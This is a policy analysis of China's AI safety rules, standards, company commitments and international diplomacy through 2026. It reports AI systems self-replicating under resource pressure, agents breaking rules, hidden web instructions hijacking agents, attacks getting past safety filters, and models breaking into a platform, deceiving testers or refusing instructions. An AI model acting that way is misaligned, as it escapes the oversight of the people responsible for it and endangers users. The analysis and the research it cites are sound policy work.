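The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and is mainly for government bodies. It fits into a system that Chinese officials have used since the early 2000s for disasters, accidents and disease outbreaks. The system has four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery. Neither the plan nor the system requires AI developers to test their models, but officials would have an existing chain of command if a serious AI incident occurred.

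In September 2025, TC260 issued non-binding emergency guidelines that apply the four phases to AI companies. Under the guidelines, companies should set up response teams, hold drills, monitor their models' inputs and outputs, and report significant incidents to regulators. In an emergency, they might suspend the service or retrain the model.

The guidelines have four levels of severity, based on business losses, social harm and the importance of the affected services and data. Concordia AI gives large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security as an example of the top level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data as an example of the second. It found only brief references to AI-aided cyberattacks in the guidelines, and none to loss of control or other dangerous misuse. Concordia AI counts three categories of incident (content, data and cyberattacks), while Zhang and colleagues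 count ten, probably because they divide the same incidents more finely.

A company whose model escaped could still use parts of these guidelines. It would have a response team and know whom to call. But it would have to classify the escape as some kind of cyberattack, and suspending the service would do little if the model were already running elsewhere.

Unlike a Californian law in force since January 2026, China's main rules do not require developers to plan for catastrophe. The Californian law requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including weapons assistance and models that evade their developer's control. They must also report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

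China's amended Cybersecurity Law ranks much higher than TC260's guidelines but is less demanding of developers. In October 2025, legislators added an article on AI that commits the state to supporting AI research, data and computing power, improving ethical guidelines, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety oversight. The article is in the chapter on support and promotion. Concordia AI concludes that it creates no new binding obligations for developers, although it gives future rules on risk monitoring a basis in national law.

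AI agents prompted much of the regulatory work in 2026. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread quickly in China early that year. AI Safety in China reports that the industry ministry, the national computer emergency center and the Ministry of State Security all issued warnings or advice within about two months. The emergency center was concerned about malicious add-ons, agents that misread what their users wanted, and hidden instructions on web pages that could trick an agent into leaking data.

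TC260 responded with a draft guide to using OpenClaw safely and a 90-page report on agents in general. The report identifies 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. Most of the threats are practical problems such as data leaks and unauthorized use of tools. The report also proposes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which could help with some forms of loss of control. Official guidelines on agents followed in May 2026, but guidelines cannot create legal duties on their own.

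The committee's separate guidance on ethical safety is similarly broad. The official commentary, in SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026), lists nine principles, including fairness, privacy, respect for life and opposition to monopolies. The seventh is that "control remains with humans", and maintaining human control is also one of the minimum requirements.

| Document | Binding? | Treatment of extreme risk |
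|---|---|---|
| Rules on algorithms (2022) and synthetic media (2023) | Yes | None |
| Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Yes | None by name, but an assessment before release |
| TC260's basic requirements (2024) | No, but companies used them to register | One sentence, with no test |
| National Emergency Response Plan (2025) | Mainly directs government bodies | Lists AI incidents alongside disasters |
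| GB/T 45654-2025 | No, but regulators rely on it | None of 31 risks |
| TC260's emergency guidelines (2025) | No | Brief references to AI-aided cyberattacks |
| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law (2025) | Yes, but with no new duties for developers | Risk monitoring in general |
| Ethics review measures (2026) | Yes | Possible, through expert review of high-risk projects |
| Rules on AI companions (2026) | Yes | None |

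### An AI law still in preparation

A comprehensive AI law could fill many of the gaps in this table. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023, but later legislative plans were vaguer. In late 2025, Concordia AI concluded that the law was still under consideration but not an urgent priority.

The government showed more interest in AI legislation in 2026. At the annual meeting of the national legislature, the justice minister promised faster research on it. On July 31, TMTPost reported that a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, had said it would speed up work on the AI Law. On November 3, an official of the same agency promised faster progress on "foundational and comprehensive" AI legislation, along with safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life of an AI system. The news outlet Caixin reported the announcement and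 noted that China still had no unified national law on AI. Neither report gave a date for one.

Three groups of legal scholars have written drafts or detailed proposals, which differ in how they treat extreme risk:

- Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences outlined a fourth version of their model law in early 2026. They want developers of foundation models to monitor and assess "extreme safety risks", and to take technical measures against catastrophes caused by loss of control or by failures that spread from one system to another. The same duties would apply to agents.
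- A group around the China University of Political Science and Law called for safety standards for the most advanced AI, emergency procedures and legal accountability for extreme risks, including misuse and loss of control.
- A team at Nanjing University wrote a 13-page "basic law" that would leave the details to later regulations. It would ban uses such as terrorism and mass unlawful surveillance, and would treat systems that might trigger systemic risk as high-risk.

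The first two would come closest to making extreme risk a legal matter, but none of these proposals has official standing. Two articles in state media argued against a unified law in April 2026, one saying that conditions were "not ripe" and the other that a systematic law would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. A planning agency's promises do not settle that dispute, because the agency does not pass laws.

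Officials continue to rely on standards. By August 2026 China had nearly 200 "key standards" for AI, a vice minister said in *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). The number shows how much the government has invested in standards, but not how many of them concern safety of any kind.

### Company commitments and voluntary thresholds

Chinese companies have promised more than the rules require. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments through a state-backed industry alliance. They pledged to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterward. The tests would include red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and checks on alignment. China Media Project quotes Scott Singer, who saw "a surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading developers in China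 and the United States.

The companies updated the text in July 2025 at a meeting convened by CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Five more joined, bringing the number that had signed at least one version to 22. The new text commits them to strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues read this as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. The text does not specify which fields or abuses count, or what test result should stop a release. In February 2026, 13 companies signed separate commitments on the safety of agents.

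Outsiders find it hard to tell whether companies keep these promises. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack abilities but did not publish the results. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025), which compares leading developers, found that the Chinese company Z.ai had begun to share more about how it assesses risk. Its reviewers still thought that developers in general tested for too few dangers and that outside reviews were far from independent.

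The most specific Chinese plan for extreme risks was the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI released in July 2025. It is separate from TC260's framework and sets two kinds of threshold for dangerous abilities. A yellow line is an early warning, and a model that approaches it needs stronger protection and more oversight. A red line marks an unacceptable risk, and crossing it can lead a developer to restrict further work on the model or its release.

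A model crosses one red line for biological weapons if it lowers the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents. Testers judge how close a model is to that line by asking it questions about hazardous biology and laboratory work. The framework also covers cyberattacks and loss of control. It asks developers to predict a model's abilities before they train it. When the laboratory tested recent models in 2025, some crossed yellow lines but none crossed a red one.

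An assessor applying the national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, counts unacceptable answers, whereas a developer using the framework assesses how dangerous the model could be if people misused it or lost control of it. But the framework is voluntary, and companies that adopt it would judge for themselves whether they had crossed a line.

### Tests of Chinese models

CAICT's test of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai provides some of the best evidence about models' ability to write attack code. It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. The results were worst when testers asked for code in ordinary language. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of outputs could do real harm without changes.

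The models' safeguards were also weak. The models refused less than 40 percent of the time when testers used more sophisticated prompts designed to get around those safeguards. When testers gave them existing code and asked them to rewrite it for a malicious purpose, they resisted in 53.7 percent of cases. Widely available models thus failed to refuse many harmful requests, months after most large Chinese developers had signed the safety commitments. The results don't show that anyone could shut down a power grid with such a model, because attack code is only one part of a major operation.

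CAICT itself noted that Chinese evaluations concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones pay more attention to frontier risks and malicious intent. In February 2026 it added deception, loss of control, self-awareness and dangerous misuse to its own tests, AI Safety Benchmark 2.0. The first results that year instead covered agents running on personal devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe tasks. CAICT had not announced when it would publish results for the new frontier risks.

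Research laboratories have gone further. The Shanghai laboratory placed 21 language models in realistic situations that gave them a reason to copy themselves, such as a sudden surge in work or a cut in their computing resources. More than half showed a tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication. A team from a Beijing university and China Mobile tested ten leading models on tasks that an agent could complete only by doing something harmful. Eight had rates of bad behavior above 65 percent. Models that reasoned better did not behave better, but they were more likely to break rules openly than to deceive. Both teams designed their experiments to tempt the models, so the rates are weak evidence of how often such behavior happens in ordinary use.

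Researchers from Chinese and American universities have also studied biological risk, testing AI models that design proteins with 429 known toxins and viral proteins. Their attacks got past the models' safety filters up to 70 percent of the time. A chatbot assessment under the national standard would not detect this problem, because the output is a protein sequence rather than an objectionable answer.

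Concordia AI's monitoring platform tracks these dangers over time by giving each model a risk index for cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. An early report, summarized in *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, found that the highest index recorded so far had risen within a year by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biology, 17 percent for chemistry and 50 percent for loss of control. The American GPT and Claude families had stable, low risk indices. The cyberattack indices of the DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax families peaked early and then declined.

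The 2026 results were more worrying. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the May report found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, the risk indices rose severalfold and several models crossed a key threshold. A new version of the platform had launched before the August update, so changes in the tests may explain part of the increase. The May results are consistent with China's rules, which give Chinese companies a strong reason to teach models to refuse requests and little reason to work on loss of control. But the platform also covers foreign models, so Chinese rules can't be the whole explanation.

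### The argument over open-weight models

Rules on public chatbots have little effect on a model that anyone can download. This became pressing in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day it overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely watched ranking for one kind of coding, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Xi praised open source in his Shanghai speech the next day, but The Wire China suggests that limits may now be necessary.

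China has strong reasons to keep releasing such models. The planning agency's spokesman said that by mid-2026, people around the world had downloaded Chinese large models more than 10 billion times. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* argues that these releases put Chinese technology into workflows worldwide and may earn China goodwill while American companies keep even their older models closed. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that the releases support China's chip industry and spread its technical standards to developing countries.

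Tech Policy Press also infers that officials did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, because they allowed all three. This inference is reasonable, but it assumes that officials had a good way to measure the risk. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, argue that China lacks adequate means to assess open models or track where they spread. Officials may therefore have allowed the releases without knowing how dangerous the models were.

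Liao and Zhang do not think open models need urgent regulation yet, but they warn that a jump in capability could change that quickly. They propose creating a permanent risk assessment center and sorting models into three tiers by how capable they are and how widely they could spread. The top tier would cover models that could cause serious harm if malicious people obtained them. The Jamestown Foundation thinks the government may adopt some form of "tiered governance" (分级管理), which would let most models stay open while restricting the few that could help someone attack a power grid or design a pathogen.

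*Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source* predicts that the government will remain committed to openness for now, but only as long as current conditions last. Companies have their own reasons to reconsider, because large models are expensive to build and free ones bring in less money. *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, published in The Strategist, reports that technicians at Moonshot said their research team favored open source while the marketing team wanted the stronger revenue of closed models. If Chinese developers release fewer open models, safety may not be the main reason.

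Some developers were showing caution by autumn. Concordia AI's briefs record a staged release of GLM-5.3 in September and curbs on cyber offense in Kimi in October. Also in October, Concordia AI judged that China's new AI export controls were "not the end of open weight". Staged release gives a developer time to find problems, but the developer cannot withdraw the weights once they are public.

### A gap, or rules that can be extended?

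One interpretation of the evidence is that China's warnings and its rules have come to address different harms. Leaders and drafters talk about preventing loss of control, while companies must prove that their chatbots avoid subversion, slander and sexism, so a company with limited time will focus on those harms. This fits China Media Project's criticism that the Party's political goals for AI seriously constrain companies and scientists.

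Lack of capacity does not fully explain the difference. The agencies finalized rules on AI companions, including specific duties and age limits, about four months after the draft. They could have required tests for weapons knowledge just as quickly, at least for the largest developers.

Zhang and colleagues are more hopeful. They agree that the rules mainly address content and security, but think regulators could build on assessment before release, continuous monitoring and incident reporting to address catastrophic risks. They also see the standard's numerical pass marks as evidence that the government is willing to set technical requirements.

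The hopeful view is most convincing for weapons. TC260 could add a 32nd risk to the appendix, write test questions on pathogens and nerve agents, and require a refusal rate much closer to 100 percent. Companies already have the staff and procedures to run such a test. It would improve the chatbots that most people use, but it would not stop someone from removing the safeguards of an open-weight model.

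To extend the system to cover loss of control, regulators would have to add a new category, test what a model does as well as what it says, and begin testing before it leaves the laboratory. The ethics committees created in 2026 might provide a way to do this, since they review projects before work begins. The yellow and red lines could serve as the thresholds.

TC260 seems to be moving slowly in this direction. In March 2026 it set up a working group on AI safety led by Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai laboratory, who called at its first meeting for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". The committee's six priorities for the year include agent safety, guardrails and a grading system for AI applications, but none mentions weapons or loss of control. The system can clearly be extended, but TC260 left out the warning about self-copying AI and biological weapons when it turned its 2024 requirements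 into the national standard for assessing chatbots.

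## Why did the framing change, and does it express concern or strategy?

Chinese warnings about extreme risk grew stronger between 2023 and 2026, while the main standard for chatbots lost its only sentence on the subject. Officials may be worried but slow to act, or the warnings may serve another purpose. Five explanations for the change are plausible, and each predicts something different about when the warnings would appear, whom they would address, and what officials would be willing to give up.

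| Explanation | Timing | Audience | Costly action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts persuaded officials | Experts warn first, and officials repeat their words | Chinese officials, often in private | Experts gain money, staff or authority |
| Foreign ideas spread to China | Chinese texts follow foreign summits and papers | Specialists first, then officials | Chinese versions of foreign tests and institutes |
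| Events caused alarm | Changes follow new models or reported misbehavior | Mostly domestic | Measures against the reported behavior |
| Diplomacy | Statements cluster around summits | Foreign governments, often in English | Little that slows Chinese companies |
| Domestic control | Language about control is old and steady | Chinese companies and officials | Strict rules on whatever threatens the Party |

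The last column matters most, because a government can issue a warning while giving up almost nothing. Delaying a Chinese company's best model would be much better evidence of concern.

### How CnAISDA came about

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a useful test case because experts, foreign summits and diplomacy all helped to create it. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs its history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents.

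One account traces the change in framing to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China signed the summit's declaration, which acknowledged that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes at the summit, and some well-connected Chinese experts began to want one for China. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panelists responded enthusiastically when Max Tegmark, author of *Life 3.0*, raised the idea.

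Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then tried to become the official institute, and some set up websites on which they claimed the role. Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. In September he showed a slide about a similar body at the United Nations. Its name was a literal translation of the Chinese name that CnAISDA later used.

Meanwhile, other governments were organizing without China. Ten members attended the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. China was not a formal member, though individual Chinese experts joined some sessions. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) reports speculation that the bureaucracy had moved slowly, that the organizers had excluded China, or that Chinese officials feared announcing an institute and then not being invited.

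CnAISDA finally appeared in February 2025, at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. It had eight member institutions:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation
- CAICT
- the China Center for Information Industry Development, which also belongs to the industry ministry and had done little work on AI safety

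Its main public advocate is Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who leads Tsinghua's CISS. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* also names Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Zhou Bowen, Zeng Yi, Wei Kai of CAICT and Xu Wei of Tsinghua as leaders. Many of them had warned about extreme risks for years.

CnAISDA has prestige but few resources. As of late 2025, it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. Britain's AI safety institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA was not set up to test models, although several of its members do so separately.

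Fu wrote that the government had supported the association's creation, and an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, later publicly confirmed this. Neither said which department was responsible for the support. Singer and colleagues think a network suited the government because the government didn't have to choose a winner among the rival groups. They conclude that the government probably supported the network mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions.

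Even the name varies with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. The founding document is more consistent in that both versions refer to "catastrophic or existential risks". But the English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that pose these risks, while the Chinese calls only for early warning (预警), which would not require anyone to decide what level of danger is unacceptable.

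### Did experts persuade officials?

The timing fits this explanation well. Xue Lan's committee demanded human control of AI before Xi did, and TC260's framework used the phrase "preventing loss of control" before he did. Xue also advises the State Council, so he had a way to reach senior officials.

Singer and colleagues suggest that the Politburo's AI study session in April 2025 may show the CnAISDA group's influence, because the official summary mentioned "unprecedented risks and challenges". But Zheng Nanning, the expert who briefed the Politburo, is not among the leaders AI Frontiers lists, and the summary is too short to show whose advice mattered. Geopolitechs is more skeptical, observing in 2025 that Chinese academics debated AI governance intensely but seemed to have little effect on policy.

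This explanation is harder to support when judged by whether officials were willing to make sacrifices. Officials gave the experts a platform abroad but no power over companies at home. They also made human control an official slogan, but not Zeng's view that developers should slow down. Experts therefore probably supplied much of the language, but officials adopted the parts compatible with rapid development.

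### Did the ideas come from abroad?

Chinese framing of catastrophic AI risk drew partly on foreign work. The Peking University team took its account of catastrophe largely from Nick Bostrom, and later borrowing was more practical. In May 2024, developers at a summit in Seoul promised to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and seven months later Chinese companies signed similar commitments. The Shanghai laboratory also used testing software from Britain's safety institute, according to AI Frontiers.

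Chinese companies signed safety commitments more readily than they carried them out. AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though compliance was also poor among companies elsewhere. DeepSeek signed the first version of China's own commitments but not the 2025 update.

However, China's warnings did not become milder in 2025, as they should have if it were simply following foreign governments. President Donald Trump withdrew his predecessor's executive order on AI within hours of taking office that January. France and India launched safety institutes the same month without discussing whether advanced AI might be hard to control. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. But China launched CnAISDA with a document that mentioned existential risk, and TC260 expanded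 its treatment of loss of control that September.

Foreign scientists probably influenced the change in framing more than foreign governments did, since Chinese experts kept meeting them and signing statements with them. The American retreat may also have made the subject more attractive to Chinese diplomats by leaving a role for another large country to fill.

### Did events cause alarm?

Incidents of AI disobedience cannot explain how the official warnings began, because most of the widely reported cases of models escaping tests or resisting shutdown came later. China's UN ambassador compared AI to a runaway horse in July 2023, and TC260 described AI seizing control in September 2024. ChatGPT's success may have encouraged the early statements, but it was evidence of capability rather than disobedience.

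Xi's Shanghai speech in July 2026 also came too early to respond to the year's most famous incident, in which OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Kristy Loke writes that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in soon after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which came out the day before Xi spoke. His speechwriters had probably finished by then.

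The sequence fits much better after July. The *People's Daily* article on the OpenAI incident, TC260's entry on misbehaving models and Qing Yuan's warning in *Qiushi* all appeared between August and November.

An earlier change followed events inside China. The May 2026 guidelines on agents came after OpenClaw spread rapidly. The Straits Times reports that the guidelines identify "operational loss of control" as a security risk and tell developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behavior. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. As this explanation predicts, the guidelines targeted domestic companies and dealt with the technology that had caused the concern, although they created no legal duties.

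Chinese companies' reactions also suggest that executives may become more worried as their own systems improve. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the kind of risk American companies were debating. He said Chinese developers might need to "speed up their pace" before they could "also feel the risks" (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). But a recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warns that agents can behave in "untrustworthy" ways.

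### Does safety language win China standing abroad?

Several warnings appeared at diplomatically useful moments. China published its Global AI Governance Initiative shortly before the Bletchley summit and introduced CnAISDA at the Paris summit. Xi spoke in Shanghai the day after 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is based there. Qing Yuan's article came out three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen.

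This explanation is weaker for developing countries, whose governments tend to want other things from China. Graylin and colleagues report that at a UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026, most nongovernmental groups that made submissions ranked safety first, while governments prioritized building their own AI capacity. China's offers reflect this priority. Qing Yuan recommends giving poorer countries computing power, training and lightweight applications, and describes WAICO as an answer to their appeals. Warnings about runaway AI probably improve China's standing more with scientists and with governments that attended the safety summits.

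Diplomatic motives also do not easily explain why some of the strongest language appeared at home and in Chinese. The Third Plenum's clause on AI oversight was part of a domestic program, and *Qiushi*'s website repeated the warning about human survival for Chinese readers. *Qiushi*'s editors know that foreign governments study it closely, so the timing before the Shenzhen meeting may still have been deliberate. But accusing "individual countries" of ruining trust between the great powers would have been odd in an article written mainly to impress Washington.

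### Does loss of control fit a state that already values control?

The 2017 national plan used the word "controllable" long before Chinese officials spoke publicly about AI escaping human control. The Party already supervises the media, companies and universities, and can easily extend that supervision to AI. Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the Party's control.

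Hengesbaugh, in *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*, develops this argument from the September 2026 article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who wanted stronger legal responsibility for AI companies. Hengesbaugh, a lawyer, considers a Chinese developer whose agent escapes a sandbox and steals government data. Existing cybersecurity and counterespionage laws could already put that developer at personal risk. This may encourage caution even without a rule on loss of control, although Hengesbaugh cites no case in China of a developer being punished this way.

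This explanation accounts for the strict content rules and for why officials so readily adopted the phrase "human control". It explains the details less well. The Party's interest in control was just as strong in 2019, when its officials did not write about models copying themselves or deceiving testers. That interest would also have given regulators a good reason to keep the 2024 warning about self-copying AI, which would have justified more supervision of companies, but they dropped it from the national standard.

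### The skeptical case

The skeptics mainly argue that foreigners hear the word "safety" and assume it means what they themselves mean by it. The researcher Alex Colville made this argument for China Media Project in July 2025, in a critique of optimistic comments by Sheehan, Singer and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Clark had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us."

Colville starts with the companies' December 2024 safety commitments, in which Singer had seen a consensus. Ten of the 17 signatories also contributed to the standards that the CAC released the following March. Those standards had been in preparation since at least February 2024, so the companies knew about them when they signed. Colville therefore concludes that by "safety" the companies probably meant a system led by the Party that puts political security first.

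For example, a set of sample test questions, partly written by an organization that helped draft the standards, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and Taiwan's democratization as harmful to national unity. Under the same questions, academic research or public art can count as extremism, and bad publicity abroad can count as a risk to national security.

Colville then asked three approved chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programs for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and DeepSeek named no programs and praised the government's protection of ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model suggested some but also promoted official initiatives. When he asked about democratization in Taiwan, Zhipu's model replied that there was no such process.

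Some Western researchers consider it a catastrophic risk in itself when AI helps authoritarian governments manipulate information and shape public opinion. If they are right, the changes made to a Chinese chatbot so that it passes its official safety assessment can make it more dangerous. Colville therefore considers important parts of the state's approach unsafe by the standards of freer societies, even if the assessment also catches some harmful answers.

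This argument is convincing about the standards but weaker about the commitments. A company can promise to test for dangerous capabilities and also obey censorship rules, so its help with one document doesn't determine the meaning of every other document it signs. The chatbot test used only a few questions. Colville also doesn't claim that Chinese scientists are insincere, and he supports dialogue on catastrophic risks.

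Later evidence from inside China supports part of his case. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended WAIC in July 2026, reports in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that people close to the regulators still described safety as a matter of security and control over information. Developers treated it as a legal obligation, paid little attention to CBRN misuse, and mostly did not prioritize loss of control. Several complained that American chip restrictions left them with less computing power for safety tests.

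A milder skeptical view is that Chinese officials take AI's dangers seriously but expect them to be manageable. The broadcaster CNA reported in September 2026 that policymakers "largely see AI as a powerful but governable technology". This view is compatible with concern, since people can think nuclear power is governable and still fear a meltdown. But it makes a pause seem unnecessary, which helps explain why official texts recommend monitoring and emergency plans instead.

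Many Chinese developers seem to be more relaxed still. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports its writer's impression that they take human-level AI seriously but not superintelligence. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Two months earlier, TC260 had described the same process as a reason for vigilance.

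Beijing's response to a proposed slowdown looks like further evidence for the skeptics. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that leading laboratories must improve their models more slowly. China's foreign ministry dismissed the essay as fearmongering, according to *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (The News International, 2026). *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the state-backed newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook".

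But the essay was a poor test of Chinese concern. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) points out that Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. He warned that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world. Any Chinese government would have rejected that package, however worried it was about losing control of AI. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown...* (Global Times, 2026) accuses the American companies of protecting their market dominance, but accepts that "legitimate safety concerns" need global discussion.

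On September 14, the Chinese state rejected an American company's warning and issued a similar one. The foreign ministry made the rebuttal, and TC260 published the warning, which was about models that deceive testers and refuse instructions.

### The reply from domestic drafting

Sheehan and Singer answer the skeptics by looking at how TC260's framework came about and what followed it. They ask whether the 2025 edition was written mainly for foreigners or for Chinese institutions, because a text meant for domestic use is more likely to reflect what its drafters think.

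There is some evidence of a foreign audience. The drafters said the first edition was meant to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and build consensus among governments. Both editions had official English translations. Thorbecke thinks the English text of the 2026 edition was clearly aimed at the West, but by then translation was routine.

Sheehan and Singer find the domestic evidence stronger. They cite the range of Chinese institutions behind the text and its release at a domestic event, even though the UN General Assembly was meeting a week later. China used the UN meetings to promote a plan for spreading AI through other countries' economies. Ten days after the release, TC260 also invited organizations to help turn the framework's risk levels into a formal standard.

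This shows that Chinese institutions were using the framework, which would be hard to explain if it were only propaganda. It is weaker evidence of concern about extreme risk, because the standards that Sheehan and Singer describe as finished covered labels for AI-generated content, an older priority. Officials could take the framework seriously as a whole while neglecting its passages on loss of control. Sheehan and Singer say that China gives more weight to development than to risk, in both words and practice.

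Paul Triolo, who attended the same Shanghai conference as Graylin, was more hopeful in their joint report. He saw a major change in thinking since 2025 and a growing division of labor, in which groups in Shanghai build tests for frontier models and groups in Beijing define the risks. One leading safety researcher joked to him that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me".

The two accounts differ largely because Triolo described safety institutes and Graylin described regulators and commercial laboratories. Graylin also noticed more interest in loss of control at some institutes, and Triolo found little sign that the Shanghai laboratory could demand access to other companies' models before release. The people who worry most about extreme risk therefore still seem to have little authority over the people building the models.

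### How both can be true

Some people in an institution may act out of concern about AI risk while others act strategically. Singer and colleagues think that CnAISDA gives the Party access to important international conversations, and that CnAISDA's leaders genuinely fear frontier AI. The government did not need to share that fear to support them.

An official can also be motivated by both concern and strategy. A minister who believes AI might escape control has a reason to seek influence over international rules, because a foreign system could cause the disaster. The minister has no reason to object if those rules also make China look responsible and American export controls look selfish.

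Strategic support can even strengthen concern. Once the government wanted a place among the safety institutes, it needed people who understood extreme risk, and that raised their status at home. Singer and colleagues argue that safety ideas spread most easily between rival countries when they fit each country's interests. But such support may end when the interest does. Geopolitechs predicted in 2025 that the planned cooperation organization, WAICO, would replace CnAISDA as China's main international vehicle, and WAICO's program is mostly about access to AI. But CnAISDA was still active at the Shanghai conference in July 2026.

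Concern and strategy would lead to different decisions if a leading Chinese model failed a test for loss of control just before its release. A government that feared the danger would delay the model even if an American competitor gained from the delay, whereas one that cared mainly about its standing could issue another warning and let the release go ahead. Chinese officials are not publicly known to have faced that choice.

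## What does the record imply for international coordination?

China and the United States have agreed to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, to hold official talks about AI and to warn each other about AI incidents. Neither government has accepted a limit on any AI model. The further steps with the most support in Chinese documents are making the warning system work and comparing methods of testing models. Foreign inspection and a slowdown have the least support, and President Trump has also rejected a slowdown.

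### From Bletchley to Lima

China accepted a warning about catastrophic harm when it signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. In a passage quoted by MIRI, the signatories also agreed that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature" and that countries can best address them together. The declaration left each country free to write its own rules.

Scientists were more specific. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, Chinese and foreign researchers proposed red lines. These don't bind any government, but they show that experts from rival countries can agree on detailed wording. The April 2026 meeting in London focused on attackers who use AI, a subject that was also central to American plans for talks with China a month later.

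Official talks began slowly. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a speaker from the Biden administration recalls that China at first gave the idea of talks a "cold shoulder", partly because of American export controls. The speaker says Chinese officials changed their minds after seeing that other countries expected the two biggest powers to lead, and that talking had little downside. This is an American reading of Chinese motives, but it is consistent with China's early commitments, which required little of the country.

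The United States and China met in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, the United States sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. Carnegie concludes that the meeting produced no meaningful progress.

That November in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that China had until then resisted a public declaration. Concordia AI describes the agreement as a product of the Geneva talks. If so, the talks were more useful than Carnegie suggests. The order of events is consistent with Concordia AI's account, but the leaders might have reached the same agreement without the talks.

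The Lima agreement covers the final decision but not the systems that inform it. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a person ordered a launch in response, a human would still have made the decision. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's CISS considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He wants China and the United States to agree on more detailed red lines instead, and to bring in other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia.

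No formal discussion of AI risks followed for about two years. However, Concordia AI reports that Xi told Trump in late 2025 that their countries had "good prospects for cooperation" in AI and other fields.

### Three summits in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that on May 19 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the planned talks one of the visit's three most important achievements and said they would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", meaning groups such as terrorists and criminal gangs.

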